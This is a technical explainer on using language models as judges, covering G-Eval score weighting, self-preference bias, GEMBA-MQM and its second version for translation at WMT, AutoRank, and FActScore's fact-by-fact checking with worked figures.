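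These results come from one model, and later work partly conflicts with them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the average of the score distribution with its most probable value. When the judge writes out its reasoning first, the distribution is often so concentrated that the two are nearly equal. Removing the reasoning spreads the distribution out, which often improved agreement, especially for the average. Whether to let a judge reason first therefore depends on how its score is taken from the distribution, and possibly on the model.

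### When the judge model hides its probabilities

Liu and colleagues' workaround for GPT-4, repeated sampling, can be used with any model that can answer the same prompt several times. Besides being noisy and costly, it gives results that depend on the temperature, because a lower temperature makes likely answers even likelier. In the worked example, a temperature of 0.3 would raise the chance of a 3 from 42% to 64% and nearly eliminate scores of 1 and 4, so 20 samples would reveal much less about the rest of the distribution. Chiang and Lee saw this effect in practice. At a temperature of 0.3, the correlation of the G-Eval prompt for coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.356, while that of the version with written analysis fell only from 0.635 to 0.589.

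Sampling a single answer takes less compute but loses more information. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) studies judges that give a yes-or-no verdict on a piece of reasoning. Its baseline score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Sampling one verdict reduces this score to a single bit, which leaves many ties and discards most of the information needed for ranking.

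Some services return only part of the distribution. The paper mentions a commercial interface that reveals only the 20 most probable tokens, which is usually enough for a scale from 1 to 5. On a scale from 0 to 100, like GEMBA's, this limit could cut off many of the less likely scores, although these would typically carry little weight.

### Tasks with less agreement about quality

News summaries have fairly settled standards, so Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues' *SLMEval* (2025) offers a different kind of test. They tried G-Eval on the daily pep talks and task-organising recommendations in a commercial to-do list app, collecting 360 human comparisons for each feature and ranking several response models. For the pep talks, the Spearman correlation between G-Eval's and the human rankings was 0.19 with probability weighting and 0.41 without it. For the recommendations, it was −0.53 with weighting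 and −0.55 without it, meaning that G-Eval tended to reverse the human ranking.

SLMEval, their own method, reached 0.48 and 0.57 using a small Llama model as the judge. The judge scores two responses side by side, and SLMEval multiplies each score by a weight for the model that wrote the response. It chooses the most even set of weights that fits a small sample of human comparisons. This makes the comparison with G-Eval rather unequal, because SLMEval uses some information about which models people preferred and G-Eval uses none. Each weight also applies to all of a model's responses, so it can't correct the judge's score for a particular one. On FairEval, a public collection of paired answers, SLMEval agreed with human preferences on 58.8% of pairs and G-Eval on 45%.

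The negative correlations concern rankings of models rather than scores for single texts, so they do not contradict the 0.514 on SummEval. They still show that a sensible-looking prompt can produce misleading scores on a new task. A small set of human ratings would have exposed the problem.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such ratings to find out which criteria matter. A language model proposes 17 scoring prompts for a task, and the program adds suitable measures from a collection of 48 existing ones. A regression on fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback then selects and weights the useful prompts and measures. The baseline was a judge model given the same instructions as the human annotators.

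With Qwen3-32B as the judge, AutoMetrics had a higher Kendall correlation than the plain judge on all five tasks (for example, 0.382 against 0.272 on product descriptions). With GPT-4o-mini, it was higher on four tasks but lower on travel plans (−0.034 against 0.199), where the dataset has only 72 examples and both figures are very uncertain. Ryan and colleagues did not include G-Eval among their baselines, so the experiment does not show whether AutoMetrics or G-Eval is better. The results suggest that learning criteria from feedback can work better than copying them from an annotation guide, at least when there is enough feedback.

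### Do judge models prefer their own writing?

A judge model may favour text written by itself or a related model, which researchers call self-preference. Liu and colleagues tested for it using pairs of news summaries, one by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, that people had already compared. They grouped the pairs by whether people had preferred the human summary, preferred the GPT-3.5 summary or found both equally good, and had G-Eval with GPT-4 score every summary. The GPT-3.5 summaries averaged higher in all three groups, even where people had preferred the freelancers' work. The gaps were small, as all the averages lay between 3.75 and 4.00.

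The human preferences in this test were very unreliable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between raters and 0 is no more than chance. Many summaries in the "human is better" group may therefore have been put there by chance, and GPT-4 may have been right to score some of the GPT-3.5 summaries higher. The judge and the writer were also different models from the same company. Liu and colleagues called the study preliminary. They worried mainly that a model trained on scores from a judge with similar preferences may learn to write text that the judge scores highly instead of text that satisfies readers.

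Later researchers have tried harder to separate bias from error. A judge that can't solve a problem may approve its own wrong answer only because it misses the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as bias only the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior one from a comparable model.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a different control. It compares the rank a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Even the Qwen model, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, placed them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they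 favoured their own answers.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got nearly the opposite result. Their judges evaluated selections that models had made, instead of text that models had written. Without labels, self-preference disappeared, and judges slightly favored selections that weren't their own. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. The two studies' results are compatible if judges respond to something in the writing itself, which a selection lacks, and respond separately to being told who the author is.

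The cause of self-preference is still unclear. One possible cause is familiarity, since a model can easily predict its own wording. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. It measures the bias with a ratio, where values above 1 indicate self-preference. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, though only 1.03 on health questions. The bias was stronger when the judge correctly identified an output as its own. These judges used explicit rubrics, so a careful written criterion like G-Eval's is probably not enough to prevent self-preference.

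Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it. But the size of the effect varies a good deal. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

Choosing a judge from another company is a reasonable precaution when all the texts come from models. It may not help when people wrote some of the texts, because the judge could favour machine writing in general.

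## Counting translation errors: GEMBA-MQM and its second version

GEMBA-DA and G-Eval both have the judge model choose a number, so the reader can't tell from a low score what is wrong with the text. GEMBA-MQM, which Kocmi and Federmann published later in 2023, has the judge model list the errors in a translation instead, and a script computes the score from the list. The method imitates MQM, the scheme that WMT's professional annotators use, and needs no reference translation.

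### From a list of errors to a score

The prompt tells the model that it is an annotator of translation quality, gives it the source segment and the translation, and names the types of error to look for. Most of them fall under accuracy (such as mistranslations and omissions), fluency (such as grammar and spelling), style or terminology. The model must also rate how serious each error is. Critical errors keep the reader from understanding the text, major errors disrupt the flow but leave the text understandable, and minor errors do neither. They cost 25, 5 and 1 points:

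*score = −(25 × critical errors + 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors)*

A translation without errors scores 0, and every other score is negative.

The prompt for the second version of GEMBA-MQM contains an annotated example, a German translation of a customer-service message. The translation omits "the account holder" and leaves the English word "involvement" in a German sentence, which are both major errors. An awkward verb form and an informal "you" are minor errors. Each major error subtracts 5 points and each minor error subtracts 1, so the score is −12.

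The annotation labels "involvement" a mistranslation, although the prompt has a separate type for untranslated text. Such slips barely affect the score, which depends almost entirely on severity. Getting the severity wrong changes the score much more, since one critical error weighs as much as five major or 25 minor ones.

Other researchers had already asked language models for error lists in 2023. AutoMQM, by Patrick Fernandes and colleagues, needed examples from human annotations of each language pair, and its developers evaluated it on only two pairs. Kocmi and Federmann wanted GEMBA-MQM to work for any language pair, so its prompt always contains the same three annotated translations. They noted that examples matched to the language and subject usually give better results.

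### An error type that caught too much

Kocmi and Federmann first tried a prompt with one more error type, "locale convention", which covers local formats for currencies, dates, names and telephone numbers. GPT-3.5-turbo overused this type, which made up 32% of the errors it marked on a Microsoft test set that pairs 15 languages with English. One Czech sentence gave a monument's admission price as 16.50 euros, and the model marked "euros" in the correct English translation as a currency error. Kocmi and Federmann guess that the model did this because the Czech Republic doesn't use the euro.

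The second version of GEMBA-MQM removed the locale error type instead of explaining it better in the prompt. About half of the locale errors then disappeared, and the model assigned the rest to other types. Terminology errors rose from about 17,000 to 290,000, which suggests that the model had only relabelled many of the false alarms.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. For Czech and German, the share of system pairs ranked correctly rose from 81.3% to 83.0%, but over all 15 languages it fell from 78.6% to 78.4%. On the WMT22 test set it fell from 89.8% to 86.5%, a difference of nine of the 274 pairs. Kocmi and Federmann attributed this drop to the test set and left the type out because the model was not using it for what they wanted to measure. Their decision makes sense given the Czech example, but the accuracy figures alone would not have justified it.

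*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in Rubricas-Experts, a method by Xu and colleagues that selects the error types to consider for each text. A broad selection caught more errors but produced more false alarms, and a narrow one improved precision.

### First at ranking systems in 2023

WMT23 provided a stricter test, because the organisers released the human ratings only after participants had submitted their scores. GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4 ranked 96.5% of system pairs in the same order as the annotators, more than any other measure. An ensemble version of xCOMET reached 95.2%, and the organisers' significance test placed both in the top group. These figures were preliminary. *GEMBA-MQM V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025) gives 94.4% for GEMBA-MQM and 92.8% for the xCOMET ensemble.

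The systems in WMT23 were easier to rank than those in WMT22, so GEMBA-MQM's 96.5% is not evidence that it improved on GEMBA-DA's 89.8%. Even BLEU ranked 85.9% of the pairs correctly in WMT23, about 15 percentage points more than the year before. On the WMT22 data, GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4 ranked 89.4% of the pairs correctly, only five pairs more than GEMBA-DA without a reference.

WMT23 also had a combined measure, which gave equal weight to pairwise accuracy over systems, Pearson's correlation over systems, accuracy over segments and Pearson's correlation over segments. GEMBA-MQM scored 0.802 on it and placed in the third group, behind the xCOMET ensemble, which scored 0.825. GEMBA-MQM was weak on single segments, where its correlation was 0.50 for English to German (xCOMET's was 0.70), 0.40 for Hebrew to English (0.56) and 0.45 for Chinese to English (0.65).

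Kocmi and Federmann objected to the use of Pearson's correlation, especially at the system level. One outlier can distort it when a language pair has only 12 systems, and it assumes a linear relation that error counts may not have. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, because GEMBA-MQM also trailed xCOMET on all three language pairs in segment-level accuracy, which doesn't use Pearson's correlation.

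Although GEMBA-MQM ranked first, Kocmi and Federmann advised against using it in academic papers to prove that one translation method is better than another. OpenAI could change or withdraw GPT-4 at any time, so a result was only valid when it was measured. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues had already found that GPT-4's performance fluctuated and declined during 2023. Kocmi and Federmann wanted more research with models that anyone can download.

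*TQLite* (2026) reports such a test, using the same prompt and the same three examples on the WMT22 data. Google's Gemma 3 models were the best open judges, while the Qwen 3 models did poorly. So the prompt can work with open models, but a user has to check which ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model, beat GPT-4 at judging single Chinese-to-English segments but was worse than other models at ranking translation systems.

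### Ten judgments instead of one

Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt of Microsoft built GEMBA-MQM V2 for the WMT25 competition. It uses GPT-4.1-mini, and its prompt contains one annotated example instead of three. The model lists the translation errors it finds in a fixed data format, with a short description of each. Minor punctuation errors lower the score by only 0.1 points.

The prompt also includes the whole source document, which supplies the context that GEMBA-DA lacked. But the model still judges one segment at a time, and the prompt doesn't include the translations of the other segments. If a translation uses two different words for the same technical term in different paragraphs, the model can't detect this, even though inconsistent terminology is on its list of error types.

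The main change is that V2 judges every segment ten times at a temperature of 0.4 and combines the scores. Junczys-Dowmunt illustrates why with a headline from the WMT24 data, "Siso's depictions of land, water center new gallery exhibition". "Center" is a verb, but the German translation turns "water center" into a noun and leaves out the exhibition. Five runs found one major and one minor error, for a score of −6. Three runs found a second major error, for a score of −11. One run found two critical errors, for −50, and another found two critical errors and a major one, for −55.

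V2 first drops any score more than two standard deviations from the mean. The ten scores have a mean of −16.8 and a standard deviation of about 18, which puts the lower limit near −53. V2 therefore drops the −55 and keeps the −50, although the two runs produced nearly the same assessment of the translation.

V2 then sorts the remaining scores from best to worst and weights each by the reciprocal of its rank *r*:

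*weighted average = Σ (1/r × score) / Σ (1/r)*

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −11 | −11 | −11 | −50 | −113 |
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 2.83 |
| Weight × score | −6.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 | −1.50 | −1.20 | −1.83 | −1.57 | −1.38 | −5.56 | −24.04 |

The result is −24.04 / 2.83, or −8.50. The plain mean of the nine scores is −12.55. If V2 had kept the −55, the weighted average would have been −10.08, so removing the outlier and weighting the rest each bring the score closer to zero.

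Junczys-Dowmunt deliberately gave the mildest judgments the most weight because he had observed that judge models often report errors that aren't there. With ten scores, the best one gets 34% of the weight and the best three get 63%. The lower scores still count because a real error may turn up in only some of the runs.

Leniency may be wrong for this headline, though, because a German reader could hardly work out from the translation what the article is about, which fits the prompt's definition of a critical error. The two harshest runs may have been the most accurate, but V2 discarded one and gave the other the lowest weight. The rule can still help on average if false alarms are more common than missed errors.

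### What the repetition gained

On the WMT24 test sets, V2 came first with an average of 0.728 over system-level and segment-level agreement. MetricX-24, which uses a reference, had 0.725. Single runs of V2 scored between 0.716 and 0.723, so none would have come first alone. The lead is only 0.003, and Junczys-Dowmunt reports no significance test. The WMT24 ratings were also public by then, which makes this a weaker test than one on unseen ratings.

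According to the paper, combining the runs beat every single run in every category, but in its results table at least one single run ranked systems better for each of the three language pairs. From English to Spanish, for example, one run reached 0.840 and the combination 0.823. On segments, the combination equalled or beat all the listed runs. Combining runs should help more there, because random errors matter less in system averages. Ten runs require ten times as many calls, so they make more sense for finding bad segments than for comparing systems.

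Like G-Eval's weighted scores, the combined scores also tie less often, because they are not limited to sums of a few fixed weights.

Junczys-Dowmunt also ran V2 on the WMT23 data, where the original GEMBA-MQM had used GPT-4. V2's segment correlations were higher on all three language pairs (0.60, 0.46 and 0.56), but it ordered fewer system pairs correctly (92.8%, compared with 94.4% for the original). V2 would have come first on this data under the WMT24 rules, ahead of the original, but fifth under the rules WMT23 used.

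### GPT-4o's drift

While developing V2, Junczys-Dowmunt ran into the problem that Kocmi and Federmann had warned about. In December 2024, GPT-4o gave results similar to those he later reported for GPT-4.1-mini. When he tried to reproduce them in May 2025 with what appeared to be the same model, the results were so much worse that he considered GPT-4o unsuitable. He could recover the original results only with an older, pinned version, a dated copy that the provider keeps unchanged.

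He gives no figures for the decline, but anyone who scored one translation system in December and another in May could have mistaken the change in the judge for a difference between the systems. Using a fixed version of the judge prevents this only while the provider keeps offering that version.

### Mixed results at WMT25

WMT25 tested V2 on 16 language pairs and on ratings it could not have seen. Lavie and colleagues report system-level results as soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how certain each ordering is, and segment-level results as an accuracy that gives credit for ties. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

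| Measure | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, single score | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4, single score | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-MQM V2 | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Large judge models led at the system level. TASER-Ref uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3, while the organisers used a short prompt to get scores from 0 to 100 from GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Two older measures came first at the segment level. YiSi-1 compares the meanings of words in the translation and the reference, and chrF counts the character sequences they share. V2 was in the third significance group for systems and the ninth for segments. Its average over both levels was 0.672, the same as chrF's.

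V2 did better on the two language pairs without references, English to Italian and English to Maasai, where it was in the top group at the system level and the second group at the segment level.

GPT-4.1, when asked for a single score, ranked systems better than V2, which lists errors, but V2 did better on segments. V2 also used the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and ten runs, so these differences could come from the model or the repetition as much as from listing errors.

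The organisers did not expect chrF and YiSi-1 to do so well, so they tested two possible explanations. They first replaced soft pairwise accuracy with ordinary pairwise accuracy, which changed little. They then left out translation systems whose developers had probably tuned them to score well on automatic measures. This raised COMET-22's system-level result from 0.709 to 0.770, but V2's only from 0.811 to 0.819. Tuning therefore explains part of the trained measures' poor results, but it had little effect on V2.

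The quality of the references also mattered. The system-level results of chrF and YiSi-1 were about 0.15 lower on language pairs where human raters ranked the reference below many machine translations than on pairs where they ranked it first. Many reference-free judge models had higher results on the pairs with poor references.

The organisers had chosen unusually difficult texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages, and most of the human ratings followed a newer scheme. They think these changes probably caused some of the unexpected results, and they ask for further analysis. One such year is not enough evidence to conclude that counting characters is the best way to score single segments.

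Lavie and colleagues also estimated how far apart two systems' scores must be for an 80% chance that human raters would find a significant difference between them. The threshold was 2.1 points for V2 and 6.1 points for GPT-4.1's single scores. They stress that these thresholds do not replace significance tests or human evaluation.

### Errors that the list misses

An error list seems more informative than a bare score, but it is useful only if the errors are real and the list includes the worst ones. V2 often failed to single out disastrous translations. Several systems at WMT25 wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each measure picked out translations that a human had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a measure finds most of these translations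 and raises few false alarms.

For English to Serbian, V2 reached 29%, compared with 73% for Claude 4 and 86% for a second human rater. For Bhojpuri, V2 reached 25% and the second rater 78%. V2 reached 76% for Egyptian Arabic, but so did a control measure that uses only the source text, because most of the Arabic translations were disastrous and flagging all of them works fairly well.

The scoring formula may be part of the problem. A text in the wrong script loses 25 points if the judge reports it as one critical error, which is less than the 30 points a long paragraph in the right script loses for six major errors.

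In a separate WMT25 task, programs had to mark the exact location of each error. The best entry, a Gemma 3 model further trained on human annotations, had an average F1 score of 13.5% against the first human annotator, compared with 47.5% for the second annotator. Another team told OpenAI's reasoning models to mark only errors they were confident about, but only about 10% of the text the models marked matched the annotator's errors. V2 did not take part, so this evidence is indirect, but it fits Junczys-Dowmunt's observation that judge models report too many errors.

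One remedy is to check each reported error. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* describes MQM-APE, a 2025 method by Lu and colleagues that uses a program to correct the translation and discards errors that turn out not to affect quality.

### GEMBA-ESA and the automatic ranking

GEMBA-ESA combines the two approaches. It follows Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which human annotators mark errors as major or minor without sorting them into types, then choose a score from 0 to 100. The score isn't calculated from the errors, but marking them first should make it more consistent. In Junczys-Dowmunt's comparison on the WMT24 data, GEMBA-ESA averaged 0.711, below V2's 0.728.

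GEMBA-ESA helped decide which translation systems got human ratings at WMT25, where 36 teams entered and the organisers could not afford to have people rate every system. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoRank, the automatic ranking used to choose them. For most languages, AutoRank combined five measures with equal weight. Two were GEMBA-ESA, one with GPT-4.1 as the judge model and one with Cohere's Command A, and the other three were trained measures.

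The scales of the five measures differ, so AutoRank first converts each system's average *x* on a measure:

*z = (x − median) / (best score − 25th percentile)*

Using the 25th percentile instead of the worst score keeps one terrible system from pushing the other systems' scores close together. AutoRank then averages the five *z* values and rescales the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the number of systems. About 18 systems per language pair went on to human evaluation, including the eight best small open systems. For the rest, the automatic ranking was the official result.

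GEMBA-ESA thus made up two fifths of the ranking, and half of it for Italian, where the organisers dropped one trained measure because there was no reference. Its two judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, were also not fully independent. When the five measures strongly disagreed about a paragraph, these two were at opposite extremes less often than any other pair.

The human ratings changed the order considerably. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in AutoRank for every language pair with human ratings except English to Bhojpuri, but human raters put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs. From English to Japanese, they gave Gemini 85.8 out of 100 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 79.9, which put Shy-hunyuan-MT in a group of systems that began at eighth place.

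Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the system's training is to blame. Its developers had used reinforcement learning, with scores from a version of xCOMET and from GEMBA run on DeepSeek V3 as the reward, so the system was trained to score well on measures closely related to those that later ranked it. Other systems whose developers used automatic measures for training, or for choosing among candidate translations, also dropped. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* had warned of a bias towards systems that choose among candidates in this way. The problem arose even though neither of AutoRank's judges was DeepSeek V3, the judge model used in training.

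Human raters still placed Shy-hunyuan-MT in the top group of small open systems for ten language pairs, and second overall for English to Russian. AutoRank's error was much larger for Egyptian Arabic. It again ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, but human raters gave the system 3.2 out of 100. They gave GPT-4.1's translations 77.0, although AutoRank had placed them well behind. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and the automatic measures largely failed to detect this.

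### Changes for WMT26

The 2026 competition made converting error lists into scores a standard step. In the error-marking task, scores start at 100 and drop by 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, to a minimum of 0 (WMT, 2026). The customer-service message with two errors of each kind would get 75 instead of −12. A major error that covers the whole segment reduces the score to 0, so text in the wrong language would get 0 if the judge recognises the error. The planned baselines include newer judge models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the 2025 ranking of judge models may not hold.

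The references for the score-prediction task also changed. In 2025, professional translators wrote them from scratch, but WMT (2026) announced that all of them would be machine translations that people had corrected or that a program had selected and checked. A measure such as chrF could now favour systems whose wording resembles the machine translation behind the reference, which makes its results hard to compare with those from 2025.

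Developers of translation systems still use judge models when human ratings come too late. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) had no official human results at submission, so it used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to rate the translations from 1 to 5. The judge wrote a brief justification with each score but did not have to list errors by type and severity.

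## Checking facts one by one: how FActScore works

GEMBA-MQM lists only the errors in a text, so a reader can't tell from its score how much the text got right. FActScore starts from a list of every fact that a response states, true or false, and reports the share that a knowledge source supports. For one response *y*, Min and colleagues define

*f(y) = number of atomic facts in y that the source supports / number of atomic facts in y*

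The FActScore of a response model is the average of *f(y)* over the prompts that the model answers. Refusals don't count against it.

FActScore averages the scores of individual responses, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. Suppose a model writes one biography with 10 facts, 9 of them supported, and another with 40 facts, 20 of them supported. Its FActScore is the mean of 90% and 50%, or 70%, although the source supports only 29 of the 50 facts, or 58%.

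Earlier researchers often judged whole sentences, but ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Anyone judging whole sentences must either fail every mixed sentence or use a label such as "partly supported", which annotators may interpret differently.

### The assumptions behind the score

The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the statements in the source don't conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific, objective statements and cover people of different nationalities, professions and levels of fame. They chose English Wikipedia as the source because it covers many people and is fairly consistent.

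Even here, the assumptions hold only roughly. When two annotators disagreed about a fact, it was usually because the fact was debatable. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer, for example, has "inventor" in its title, but someone else had invented the metal detector about forty years before Fischer patented one. Wikipedia also sometimes contradicts itself, as it does about the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See.

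FActScore labels a true statement "Not-supported" if Wikipedia omits it. Min and colleagues searched the web for evidence of 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had stated about little-known people, and found support for three. They concluded that Wikipedia's coverage was good enough.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a much larger gap. They checked biographies by versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, first against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and the ranking of the versions changed. For the untrained version, the share of supported claims fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. It made 27.6 claims per biography, of which the web supported 12.0 and the article 5.5, so at least 29% of the claims without support in the article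 had support elsewhere, compared with 10% in the 2023 check.

The two checks aren't quite equivalent, because the annotators in 2023 could search all of Wikipedia, while Amatya and colleagues' program was given only short passages from one article. It may have missed supporting text elsewhere in that article. Still, a low FActScore for an obscure person can be partly due to a Wikipedia article that contains little information.

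### One sentence, eight facts

Min and colleagues give an annotated sentence from a biography of Ylona Garcia, which says that she has appeared in various television shows and names three of them. If this sentence were the whole biography, the score would come from these eight facts:

| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been in various TV shows | Supported |
| One of them was *ASAP* | Supported |
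| The letters are short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television show | Supported |
| Garcia had a part in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not-supported |
| *Annika PINTAsera* is a television show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia had a part in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not-supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show | Irrelevant |

The score is 4/8, or 50%. The last fact is irrelevant because a biography of Garcia doesn't need to describe a show if she wasn't in it. Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, so each unsupported role adds two facts that count against the score. Without the irrelevant facts, the score would be 4/6, or 67%.

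Equal weighting also makes the score depend on how finely a program splits a sentence. Garcia's appearance in *ASAP* counts as three supported facts, two of which are about the show and not about her.

### What the human annotators found

For the human study, Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four world regions. They asked for a biography of each person from InstructGPT (an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT), ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with web search.

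InstructGPT split the biographies into facts, and annotators corrected the result, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour qualification test then labelled each fact. In the table, the shares of the three labels cover all prompts, and refusals make up the rest.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
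| Facts per response | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| Irrelevant | 14.0% | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| Irrelevant | 14.0% | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Agreement between annotators | 96% | 90% | 88% |

ChatGPT's score is 50.0 divided by 85.8, or 58.3%. The agreement figures, which come from the tenth of the data that two people labelled, are high but include agreement by chance. Two people who labelled PerplexityAI's facts at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree on about 55% of them.

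PerplexityAI's score looks low for a system that could have copied from Wikipedia. Irrelevant facts lowered it more than unsupported ones did, because the system often copied search results that had little to do with the person. If irrelevant facts didn't count, PerplexityAI would score about 85%, ChatGPT about 65% and InstructGPT about 49%. PerplexityAI's citations were a poor guide to accuracy, since 36.0% of its supported sentences had one, compared with 37.6% of unsupported sentences.

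Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that had been labeled unsupported and found that three of the labels were wrong, usually because the information was on a different Wikipedia page. Most of the other facts either contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia or were missing from a page that would have mentioned them if they were true.

All three response models did worse on less famous people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the least-known. Its overall score of 58.3% would have been much higher if the test had covered only celebrities instead of sampling evenly across levels of fame.

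Newer models show the same pattern. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) used a modified FActScore on English texts about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on the most popular subjects in the three categories, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on the least popular.

Accuracy also fell towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest this happens because biographies tend to open with facts that appear often in training data, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake can lead to later ones. A test made up only of short-answer questions would not detect this decline.

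### Replacing the annotators

The automatic version repeats the annotators' work with programs. It cuts the response into sentences, and InstructGPT splits each sentence into facts, this time without human correction. For each fact, a retrieval program picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia article. The program then asks the judge model "True or False?" and takes the word with the higher probability as the verdict. If the service doesn't provide probabilities, the program looks for one of the words in the written answer.

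Min and colleagues also tried turning each fact into a question and comparing the judge's answer with the expected one. This worked less well because the questions were often vague. For example, the judge answered a question about Samuel Oboh's job with "Vice President" instead of the expected "Architect", so the program marked a correct fact as unsupported.

An optional second check uses a masked language model, which predicts hidden words. The program hides each token of the fact in turn, and the model estimates how likely the original token is, given similar text in the source. The fact passes this check if the average probability is above 0.3, and it counts as supported only if it passes both checks.

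The second check can catch errors that come from what the judge learned in training. An early LLaMA judge labeled the unsupported fact that Oboh is Nigerian "True" even with the retrieved passages, apparently because of the name. The masked model rejected the fact based on a passage that calls Oboh a Canadian architect.

The table compares the scores from these procedures with the human scores. The LLaMA judge was a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions.

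| Source of the labels | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Random labels | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaMA, no passages | 49.6% | 50.5% | 36.8% |
| LLaMA, with passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| LLaMA, with passages and second check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT, with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
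| ChatGPT, with passages and second check | 37.3% | 53.6% | 62.8% |

### Is the error really under 2%?

The paper's abstract reports an error of less than 2%, which holds only if the best procedure is chosen separately for each response model. LLaMA with the second check differs from the human scores by 1.4 percentage points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. The ChatGPT judge with passages differs by 0.8 points for PerplexityAI, but by 5.1 for InstructGPT and 6.8 for ChatGPT.

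Someone testing a new response model has no human score to help pick the best procedure. Estimates for ChatGPT's biographies range from 50.5% to 90.1% depending on the procedure, and from 53.6% to 75.4% even among the language-model judges that see passages. Min and colleagues recommend running both of their preferred procedures and reporting how closely the results correlate.

Wrong verdicts can cancel out in an average, so random labels miss InstructGPT's human score by only 7.5 points, while the LLaMA judge with passages misses it by 14.1. The random labels come this close only because InstructGPT's human score is near 50%.

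To see how the cancelling works, let *s* be the true share of supported facts, *a* the share of supported facts that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of unsupported facts that it wrongly accepts. Then

*estimated score = s × a + (1 − s) × b*

*error = (1 − s) × b − s × (1 − a)*

The first term of the error comes from facts the judge wrongly accepts, and the second from facts it wrongly rejects. For example, a hypothetical judge that accepts 85% of supported facts and 20% of unsupported ones would give a model with a true score of 58.3% a score of 57.9%. The error is only 0.4 points, although 17% of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

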